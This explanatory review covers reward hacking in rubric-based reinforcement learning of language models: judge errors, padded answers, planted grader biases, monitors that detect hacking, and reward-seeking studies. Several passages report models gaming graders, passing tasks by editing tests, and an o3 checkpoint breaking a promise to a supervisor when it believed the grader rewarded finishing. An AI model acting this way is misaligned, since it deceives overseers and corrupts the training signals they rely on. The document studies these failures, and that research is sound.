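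Item-specific rubrics make the last part of step 4 harder. With a generic rubric, the judge gives 20 verdicts on every criterion across 20 anchor answers. If each anchor answers a different question and has its own rubric, the judge gives only one verdict on each criterion. The developer can then detect a general change in severity, but not a change in how the judge reads a single criterion. For the criteria that matter most, such as safety warnings, the developer needs several anchor answers to the same question.

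If the judge has changed, it is safest to re-score the old answers with the new version. When that is too expensive, the developer can use the anchors to estimate a correction. On average, corrections estimated from 100 anchors removed almost all of the 133-point fall between the Sonnet versions, though any single correction could be off by about 13 points in either direction.

Correcting the average score can't fix wrong scores for individual answers. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays were passed by people but failed by Nova Lite. A correction based on 100 anchors reduced this share to 10%, but Nova Lite now passed another 16% that people had failed, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong.

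## How do models learn to exploit the rubric they are trained on?

The answer to the ibuprofen question names paracetamol without its daily limit, so it should miss the 3-point criterion and score 11/14. If the judge overlooks the missing limit, the answer scores 14/14. This is a single wrong verdict in a test, but in training the mistake can spread to other answers.

The rubric experiments in this section all used a training algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's score with those of the whole group of answers that the model wrote to the same question:

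**advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores**

The algorithm then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model writes 16 answers that all name paracetamol without a limit, and the judge wrongly gives two of them 14/14. Those two have an advantage of +2.6 and the other 14 have −0.4, so the algorithm strongly reinforces two answers that are no better than the rest.

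Random mistakes by the judge do little lasting harm, because they benefit different answers each time. But suppose both answers said to take paracetamol "at the recommended dose", and the judge tends to accept that phrase as a daily limit. Training then consistently rewards the phrase, and the model learns to use it for other drugs and other questions. A mistake that affected one answer in eight now affects nearly all of them, even though the model has never seen the rubric.

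The mistake also removes the incentive to meet the criterion. An answer with the real limit gets the same 14/14 as one with the phrase, so the algorithm doesn't favour it. The phrase is also easier to write because it doesn't require the correct number.

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can raise its score without improving its answer. It can exploit the judge's errors in applying the rubric, as in this example, or exploit what the rubric leaves out, which even a judge that applied the rubric perfectly would miss.

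### Exploiting the judge's errors

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, the small model from *Rubrics as Rewards*, in four runs. Two runs used about 12,500 medical prompts and two used about 19,800 science prompts, all with rubrics from RubricHub. In each field, one run used a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The weak judge agreed with the majority of the reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

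Every 25 training steps, the researchers had the model answer the same 300 test questions and looked at the criteria that had just gained credit from the training judge. From these they calculated:

**exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria**

If criteria worth a total of 10 points gain credit and all three reference judges reject one worth 3 points, the rate is 30%. A credit is left out of the numerator if even one reference judge agrees with it, so Mahmoud and colleagues treat the figures as lower bounds.

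| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the newly gained credit was for criteria that no reference judge marked as met. This share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points for larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

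Part of that rise may be due to chance. The model's wording varies between checkpoints, which switches some verdicts to "met", and some of those credits are wrong. Once real improvement slows, these chance switches make up more of the new credits, so the rate can rise even if the model has learned no new exploits.

The scores are better evidence. In the weak-judge medical run, the training judge's score kept climbing, while the reference judges' score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36. On HealthBench, which used physicians' criteria and a different judge, the model also improved at first, from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. When trained with the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same divergence in *Rubric Dropout*, where a stronger judge's score peaked at 31% around step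 240 while the training judge's climbed to 72%. Training with a weak judge helped at first, and in Mahmoud and colleagues' run the model still finished better than it started.

The reference judges are also models, and they make mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per field. The reference judges' macro F1 was 0.79–0.81, against 0.75–0.76 for the weak training judge. But the strong training judge scored 0.80, about the same as the reference judges, so some of the credits they rejected in the strong-judge runs may have been correct.

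### Three kinds of wrong credit

Across the four runs, the reference judges unanimously rejected 53,447 credits. GPT-5.4 read the judges' written explanations and described why each error occurred, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. The ibuprofen examples in this table are invented.

| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36.0% | Credits paracetamol without its daily limit |
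| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Credits "avoid ibuprofen with blood thinners" as stating the bleeding risk |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Credits a warning about an upset stomach as stating the bleeding risk |

The most common specific error, at 32.9%, was marking a criterion as met when only one of its two required parts was present. Judges made this error even though their instructions told them to mark a criterion as unmet if any part was missing. The figure suggests that compound criteria are a serious weakness in training, though it doesn't show how many errors splitting them would prevent.

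The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the three types reflect basic difficulties in checking rubrics, which a better judge reduces but doesn't eliminate. They may be right, but some of the similarity could come from the sorting, because the categories are broad and the same two models described and sorted every case.

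### The same rubrics with different judges

The choice of judge can also affect which habits a model picks up. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the *Rubrics as Rewards* questions five times, using the same rubrics but a different judge each time. On the English part of HealthBench, the five trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339, compared with 0.257 before training. The gap between the best and worst judge was therefore about as large as the gain from training with the worst one.

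The models' answers also grew longer by very different amounts. Liu and colleagues report the lengths for four of the judges on 1,000 questions:

| Training judge | Average length, in characters | Answers reaching 4,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 1,610 | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3,016 | 16% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3,869 | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4,260 | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4,742 | 97% |

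This test cut answers off at about 4,000 characters, and the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266. With a much higher limit, all five trained models beat the untrained one. The long answers did contain things the rubrics rewarded, but someone who read only the first page would have been better off with the untrained model.

GPT-OSS-120B was the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, so a judge that is accurate on individual criteria can still encourage very long answers. Unlike in that study, though, Liu and colleagues' judges read the whole rubric and gave each answer a single rating, so a general preference for length could affect the rating more.

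### When should training stop?

In the weak-judge runs, the training judge's score was highest at or near the end of training, so developers couldn't tell from it that the answers had stopped improving. Scoring every checkpoint with three expensive reference judges would show this, but many developers can't afford that. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the *self-internalization gap*, calculated from the trained model's own probabilities.

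For each test question, the model writes ten answers with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable the same model makes those answers, token by token (a token is a word or part of one), with the rubric in view and without it:

**gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it**

If a typical token has a probability of 0.60 with the rubric and 0.45 without it, the gap is ln 0.45 − ln 0.60, or −0.29. A gap close to zero means that the model now writes much the same way without the rubric as with it. Answers written with the rubric are a good target because, in medicine, even the untrained model scored 0.75 with the reference judges when it could see the rubric, about twice the trained model's score without it.

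The gap tracked the reference score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run. With the weak judge, it peaked partway through training, always within 100 steps of the reference score's peak. Longer answers don't seem to explain this, because answers grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing. In the tests on three sizes of model, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% of the reference score, a small improvement over the 0.45–1.81% lost by stopping at the training judge's peak.

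The gap also can't be used to detect that a rubric is a poor guide, because it measures how fully the model has absorbed the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until near the end, as it should if training were going well.

### Exploiting what the rubric leaves out

That same run produced the clearest example of the second route. Mahmoud and colleagues had the reference judges compare the trained model's answers with the untrained model's on 500 medical prompts. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

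| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness was the only quality that improved, and the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. In the science run with the strong judge, the overall decline was much smaller, at 0.31 points. The runs with the weak judge had larger declines in both fields, at 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science.

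Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the balance of the rubrics is responsible. *Presence criteria*, which reward an answer for containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight, while *absence criteria*, which reward it for avoiding a fault or error, carried only 8.6%. This imbalance is understandable, because it is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways it could go wrong. It gives models an incentive like that of medical students who expect to be graded with a checklist and so ask as many questions as they can.

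During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was in safety disclaimers, from 26% to 60%. But the safety rating didn't rise, so the extra disclaimers seem to have earned points without making the answers safer.

A rubric can also fail because one of its criteria has a loophole, which *CARE* (2026) distinguishes from a missing criterion. The answer that recommended aspirin to someone on a blood thinner exploited such a loophole, because the criterion "names an alternative painkiller" doesn't require the alternative to be safe.

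The link between presence criteria and worse answers is only a correlation. When the model met more presence criteria on a given prompt, its answer also tended to be longer, with more factual claims and more false ones. But the proportion of claims that were false was unrelated to how many presence criteria the model met, so the answers contained more errors largely because they contained more claims.

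This matters for the ratings because the judges without the rubric still had detailed instructions. They had to base the factual correctness score on the number of false claims, and rate a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. In effect, they used a generic rubric that was strict about length. A short answer may well serve a patient better, but different instructions could have produced a smaller reversal. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each setting only once, and no people rated the answers.

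The same trained model did better on HealthBench questions, where its overall rating without the rubric fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. The smaller fall is probably due to the questions. HealthBench also gives absence criteria more weight (22.5%), but that can't explain the difference, because the model trained on RubricHub's criteria in both cases.

### Is the adding up to blame?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) goes further towards a causal explanation by training Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on RubricHub's medical rubrics and scoring them in two ways. The ordinary HealthBench score is based on criteria for each conversation. The other score uses only the criteria that HealthBench's physicians had agreed on for many conversations, such as whether a reply states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised the smaller model's ordinary score from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered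 its score on the agreed criteria from 54.1 to 26.0.

One test prompt was "My baby has a fever". The trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which required that the reply not bury the advice to seek care in a long text.

Before any training, the researchers had also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how the rubric score changed, in points out of 100:

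| Edit | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Rewording without changing the meaning | about +1 |
| Naming a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Recommending an unnecessary, risky test | +0.3 |
| Deleting the most important advice | −0.9 |

When a rubric adds up points, each criterion contributes its weight multiplied by the probability that the answer meets it, however hard it is to meet. A model could therefore score higher by dropping its main recommendation and naming an extra condition, if the condition earned more points. Telling someone to ask a pharmacist takes one sentence and suits almost any question about medicines, while working out whether a symptom is an emergency takes medical reasoning that a small model often gets wrong. If both earn similar points, the model can raise its score faster by learning the easier one.

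To test this explanation, the researchers trained more models, changing one thing at a time. Making the answers 42% shorter did not restore the second score, so length alone wasn't the cause. Requiring groups of criteria to be met together, with the wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the loss. Having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40% of it. The way a rubric combines its criteria therefore explains part of the loss, but more than half remains unexplained.

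The damage also depended on the subject. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answers in 66% of medical comparisons and GPT-5.6 Luna in 94%. In writing, both judges almost always preferred the trained model. In science, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model 1% of the time and Luna 90%. That disagreement shows how much any claim about "real" quality depends on the judge, and it makes Mahmoud and colleagues' medical result look more secure than their science result.

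### Planting a bias in the judge

With an ordinary judge, it is hard to say which bias a model has exploited or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a known bias. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge gives an answer a clean rubric score and a second checks only whether it has a particular feature:

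**training score = clean score + 0.5 × bonus**

The bonus is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues tried four features: certain words, a certain output format, blessings, and praise for the answer itself. They trained Qwen3-4B with a bonus for each feature in turn, on HealthBench and on instruction-following tasks.

The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs, where the training score kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. The two exceptions were the runs with blessings in the instruction tasks and the special format in the health questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were too rare for the model to come across. GRPO can only reinforce a feature that appears in at least one answer in a group.

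Hacking began much sooner in some cases than in others, and Wang and colleagues found a partial explanation in the first 60 training steps. They divided the odds that a successful answer had the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. If 10% of successful answers and 17% of unsuccessful ones contained self-praise, for example, this odds ratio would be 0.54.

| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
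|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each task, hacking began sooner when the odds ratio was higher. A feature that often accompanies good work becomes more common as the model improves, which gives the algorithm more chances to reward it. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but if the pattern holds, the most worrying biases are those toward features that are common in good work. A judge's bias toward long answers or disclaimers would be easy to discover during training, because good medical answers are often long and include disclaimers.

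Once the model had found a bias, it seemed to exploit it faster when the feature was easier to produce. In five of the six runs, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the format, which the untrained model produced 66% of the time when Wang and colleagues asked for it, compared with 95–100% for the other features. Changing the size of the bonus barely affected how quickly the format spread.

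The hacked models did worse on the tasks they had trained on than a model trained with the clean score alone, which improved from 42.8 to 47.4 on HealthBench. With a planted preference for certain words, the result rose only to 44.4, and with one for blessings, to 43.2. A planted preference for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. In the first two cases, a developer could see the modest improvement and not realise that the bias had removed more than half of the possible gain.

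Wang and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could detect the hacking from the training logs, without knowing the planted bias or the clean score. The best version of the agent compared answers from early and late in training, and it identified when the hacking began to within 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Self-praise in a single answer might only look odd, but the trend is obvious when nearly every answer starts to include it.

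A planted bias is much simpler than a natural one. The bonus is large, and the second judge checks for only one feature. Real judges have many weaker biases, so a model might take longer to find them, and an agent might have more trouble detecting the result.

### Would stronger models do the same?

These experiments all trained models with at most 32 billion parameters, mostly between 4 and 8 billion. The models learned by trial and error and showed no sign of detecting that a judge was grading them. A more capable model might infer what its grader rewards and aim for that directly.

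Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied this possibility at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it has an internal representation of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. In an accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they explain that neither reward-seeking nor reward hacking implies the other. The model that learns to write "at the recommended dose" is hacking its reward without any idea of a grader. A reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it believes its grader rewards good behaviour.

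That makes reward-seeking hard to observe, so Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which OpenAI's automatic grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on a set with the preferences swapped. If both copies wrote code in the style they believed the grader liked, the researchers could rule out that the models were trying to please users.

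They applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, before any safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its choices between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

A second experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a tool, then found it couldn't finish its task without that tool. The documents stated either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

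| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Training a model to cheat seems to make it cater more to what it thinks the grader prefers. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks in which they learned to pass by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues measured how far each model's coding style shifted towards the grader's supposed preference. In GPT-OSS-120B, the shift grew from 33 percentage points before the training to 86 after it. In Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it grew from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

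Newer models show signs of this too. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader lowered the training score, which suggests that the model was using that representation to earn points.

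None of this research involved rubrics. The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, where automatic tests had usually graded the model's work. Training on fictional documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways.

If the tendency does carry over to rubrics, it would remove a limit that CHERRL revealed, which is that a small model can't exploit a bias until it happens to write an answer that triggers it. A stronger model could guess that a medical rubric probably rewards disclaimers, a list of warning signs and advice to see a doctor, and include all of them from the start. It would also be better at meeting difficult criteria honestly, and no experiment has yet shown which effect would be larger.

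## Are item-specific rubrics easier to exploit than other rewards?

A model that exploits its rubric might have exploited another reward just as much. Developers who stop using rubrics still need some score to train on, and they usually have four alternatives. The shortcuts in this table are invented examples for the ibuprofen question.

| Reward | How it works | A shortcut it might reward |
|---|---|---|
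| Learned reward model | A model trained on many choices between two answers predicts how much people would like a new one | Tidy formatting and a confident tone |
| Overall rating | A judge reads the answer and gives it one score | A long answer that sounds expert |
| Generic rubric | A judge applies the same criteria to every question | A closing line saying that all the information is accurate |
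| Check of the final answer | Software or a judge compares the conclusion with the correct one | "No, it isn't safe", followed by a wrong explanation |

### Checklists against learned reward models

Exploitation of learned reward models is an older problem than exploitation of rubrics. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one reward model as a "gold standard" in place of human raters, trained other reward models on its choices, and then optimised language models against those other models. The gold-standard score rose at first, then fell as the language model moved further from its starting point, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). The reference judges' scores followed a similar curve in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with a weak judge.

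*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared checklists with three of the four alternatives. Qwen2.5-72B wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 requests that people had made to chatbots, and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each request. The larger model scored both answers on every checklist item, with help from programs for requirements that software can check. The researchers then trained the smaller model to prefer the higher-scoring answer, and repeated the training with other rewards. The first two benchmarks below measure how many of a request's requirements an answer meets. The last two measure how often a judge prefers the answer to one from GPT-4.

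| Reward | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 82.6 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork, a learned reward model | 79.4 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM, a learned reward model | 81.2 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Overall rating | 81.5 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Ratings of four generic qualities | 80.8 | 80.0 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
| Checklists | 84.4 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

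Only the checklists improved all four results. But Skywork did slightly better on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval, and the two benchmarks where checklists did best are themselves similar to checklists.

The comparison with the overall rating is cleaner, because the same 72B model gave both kinds of score. In one example, it rated two Spanish translations of "Hello how are you doing?", one correct and the other garbled text in several languages. Both got an overall rating of 100, but with the checklist the correct translation got 95 and the garbled one got 0. The checking programs don't explain the whole advantage, since checklists still beat the overall rating on FollowBench without them.

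This is good evidence that checklists make useful rewards, but it is little evidence of whether they resist exploitation. Viswanathan and colleagues scored all the answers before training began, so the model couldn't find the judge's weaknesses in the usual way, by getting scores for new kinds of answers it had learned to write.

Even so, models in their early experiments sometimes exploited the checklists by writing an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. To prevent this, the researchers added a criterion with the maximum weight to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the request directly, leave out unnecessary information, and suit its context. The checklists in the table were therefore partly generic, and had a defence against padding that the learned reward models lacked.

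### Specific rubrics against ratings and generic criteria

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, the judge scored new answers throughout training, so the models had more opportunity to exploit it. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others:

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
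| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

A rubric that a model wrote from the question alone was about as useful as a reference answer, and combining the two worked best. In another test, which used model-written medical rubrics and four judges, rubrics had a smaller advantage over a plain rating, ranging from 0.1 percentage points with Qwen-14B as the judge to 4.7 with Qwen-7B.

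Gunjal and colleagues also trained a model with four generic criteria: correctness, completeness, conciseness and practical usefulness. It did worse than the models trained on specific rubrics. The researchers explain that generic criteria miss what a particular question requires and the mistakes people commonly make on it.

That is plausible, but the two kinds of rubric differed in more than specificity. The generic one had four equally weighted criteria, while the specific ones had at least seven with different weights. HealthBench also grades answers with specific rubrics, so training on similar ones prepares a model for that test. Conciseness was one of the generic criteria, and a model that learns to be concise will mention fewer of the points physicians listed. Mahmoud and colleagues found that rubric training harmed conciseness more than any other quality. A lower HealthBench score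 could therefore partly reflect less padding.

Better evidence comes from GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with no rubric. Models trained with the best rubric method scored up to 7% higher (in relative terms) than those trained with an overall rating, so they had evidently learned something besides how to satisfy rubrics. But Gunjal and colleagues didn't compare the trained models' answers without a rubric, which means their results can't show which reward the models exploited more.

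A judge's overall verdict can work well as a reward if the judge's confidence in an answer matches the chance that the answer is right. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used about a hundred labelled examples to correct a judge's confidence, then trained a small model on mathematics with that judge. The judge never saw the correct answers, but the model improved by 4.65 points on a standard test, as much as it did when trained with the answer key. The judge was a worse reward than the key on 1,758 problems that the original model mostly failed. There, it gave the model's answers an average 28% chance of being correct, when only 17% were. A judge without an answer key therefore seems easiest to exploit on problems the model usually gets wrong.

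### Why the best answers matter most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that reward hacking comes mainly from errors in ranking the best answers. The argument goes as follows:

1. Training tries to raise the reward while keeping the model close to its original behaviour. A number called β sets how strongly the algorithm holds the model back.
2. The ideal result of this trade-off multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(reward ÷ β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If β is small, answers with the highest rewards become far more likely than the rest.
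3. Rank the original model's answers by true quality, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Suppose the reward also runs from 0 to 1 but puts some answers in the wrong order.
4. The average true quality after training is then a weighted average, in which an answer with reward u has the weight e^(u/β):

**average quality = ∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du ÷ ∫₀¹ e^(u/β) du**

Here q(u) is the true quality of the answer that gets reward u. When β is 0.1, the 10% of answers with the highest rewards get 63% of the total weight, and the 10% with the lowest rewards get less than 0.01%.

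The formula gives the averages below for three rewards: one that ranks every answer correctly, one that reverses the order of the worse half, and one that reverses the order of the better half. The average before training is 0.50.

| Reward | Light training (β = 1) | Moderate (β = 0.2) | Heavy (β = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Worse half reversed | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
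| Better half reversed | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

Both faulty rewards misplace half the answers. Mistakes among the weaker answers reduce quality by almost nothing, but with mistakes among the better ones, quality rises for a while and then loses nearly all of the gain, which is the usual pattern of reward hacking.

The theory assumes that two equally good answers always get the same reward, so it leaves out an important kind of error, in which the judge prefers the longer of the two. The theory also applies to any reward and doesn't obviously favour rubrics. Zhang and colleagues point out that a rubric often gives the same score to an excellent answer and a merely great one.

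To solve this, they show a model the two highest-scoring answers and have it revise the rubric to distinguish between them. In one example, two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eye, and both scored 18/20. Among other changes, the model added a criterion for saying that the patient needs an urgent scan, and the scores became 25/27 and 22/27.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B-Base on 5,000 medical questions. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and supplied the preferences for training the reward models. It then compared each trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

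| Reward | Preferred to Qwen3-8B | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the original model's answers | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Learned from those and Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Rubric written from the question alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubric revised with one pair of Gemini 2.5 Pro answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubric revised with four pairs of answers from a pool of 16 models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

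The unrevised rubric was no better than a learned reward model on HealthBench and did worse in the direct comparisons. The most thoroughly revised rubric beat both reward models, but it drew on answers from 16 strong models, while the reward models were trained on answers from at most two. The reward models were also trained on only 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, whereas Zhang and colleagues mention others trained on as many as 20 million examples.

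In longer runs, models trained with rubrics that were unrevised or revised only once peaked early and then got rapidly worse. Models trained with the most thoroughly revised rubrics declined much later. This supports the theory, because the revisions were meant to improve the ranking of good answers. But the longer runs compared rubrics only with one another, so they don't show whether a learned reward model would have failed sooner.

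The revised rubrics were also still poor at the task that matters most according to the theory. When both answers came from the stronger Qwen3-8B, rubric scores matched GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time before revision and 47.9% after, with ties counted as wrong. For answers from the weaker model, these figures were 66.2% and 69.8%. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the results so that disagreement between two models couldn't confuse the comparison, but their preference test would miss any flaw that GPT-4.1 overlooks in both roles.

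### Right answers from unsound reasoning

A check of the final answer can be nearly impossible to pass with a wrong answer, but it doesn't test how the model got there. For example, cancelling the 6s in 16/64 is invalid but gives the correct answer, 1/4. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, a study of correct answers that models reach by unsound steps. In the most striking kind, which they call a "miracle step", a model gets stuck and then suddenly writes the right result without deriving it.

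They suspect that the model has often memorised the answer. When the model had to answer without any working, its 64 most likely answers included the correct one for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of unsound solution. Rewarding the final answer reinforces a recalled answer as much as a derived one.

The alternative reward used a rubric that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for each problem. The criteria targeted known faults, for instance by requiring a solution to justify its steps or check that it never divides by zero. Gemini scored sample solutions with these rubrics, and a small model learned to reproduce the scores. That model then judged Qwen3-4B-Base's solutions as it trained on about 9,000 problems. A second copy of Qwen3-4B-Base trained on the same problems but received 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

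| Fault in solutions with correct answers | Trained on final answers | Trained on rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Skipping necessary conditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unproven assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that don't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

The researchers allowed each model 1,024 attempts at each problem on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model trained on rubrics produced at least one correct and sound solution for 62.6% of the problems, compared with 26.7% for the other model.

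This is the strongest evidence that specific rubrics can prevent exploitation, because the researchers looked for a particular shortcut and found much less of it. But Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the training scores and judged which solutions were sound. Its judgments mostly matched those of human experts and didn't favour the rubric-trained model, so bias in the final grading probably doesn't explain the result, but help from a stronger model during training might. Mang and colleagues say they can't separate this help from the effect of the rubrics, because they never had Gemini score solutions without them.

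The rubric-trained model also wrote longer solutions. Mang and colleagues argue that this wasn't padding, because longer solutions were less likely to be correct (a correlation of −0.24). But padding could produce the same correlation, and so could harder problems that need more work. A better test would be whether the judge gave extra credit for length.

Final-answer checks are also easier to fool when a language model does the checking. *MEMENTO* (2026), which trained agents to work through long documents, reports frequent hacking of its judge in early experiments. It now screens answers for hedging, ambiguity, special tokens and excessive length before checking whether they are correct. Hedging is an obvious shortcut because an answer that names both candidates may seem to match the reference if either is right. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) also treats judges that have a reference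 answer as exploitable, and measures before training how often they wrongly accept particular strings of text.

Models can exploit even software checks if the checks cover only part of the task. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) studied models trained on instructions that a program can verify. GPT-5.6 Sol compared their answers with those of a model whose training included a correction for hacking, and the corrected model won 78.1% of the time (counting ties as half). The ordinary training had apparently taught models to pass the checks while making the rest of the answer somewhat worse.

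A developer who only needs the right answer may not mind unsound steps. If the reasoning matters too, rubrics can supplement a check of the final answer. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), training that used answer checks for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than training that used either alone.

### Is a list an easier target?

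One argument against rubrics is that their consistency makes them easier for a model to exploit. If a judge's score for the same answer varied widely between readings, a shortcut would work only some of the time and the model would learn it slowly. With an explicit list of criteria, the same phrase can earn the same points every time. Mahmoud and colleagues' models did increasingly write as if they could see the rubric.

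Consistency makes a reward easier to learn, and so easier to exploit, but rubrics aren't the only consistent rewards. A learned reward model with fixed parameters normally gives the same answer the same score, and this didn't prevent exploitation in Gao and colleagues' experiments. In Yamauchi and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's overall ratings were almost as consistent without criteria as with them. A developer can also read a rubric and find the criterion with the loophole, which is much harder to do with a reward model's parameters.

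A stronger argument is that rubrics mostly reward content, because faults are harder to foresee. In the medical rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues published, only 13.1% of the criteria were labelled "pitfall". In a separate experiment, the trained model scored 37.2% on HealthBench whether or not the rubrics included pitfalls. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that predicting which mistakes will matter is hard for a model.

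The wording of these pitfalls may also have made them less useful. Gunjal and colleagues instructed the model to begin each one with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". In their example, about a patient whose blood is too acidic, the only pitfall is failing to mention the risks of correcting the acidity too fast. Penalising that omission gives a model the same incentive as rewarding the statement, so some of the 13.1% were in effect presence criteria.

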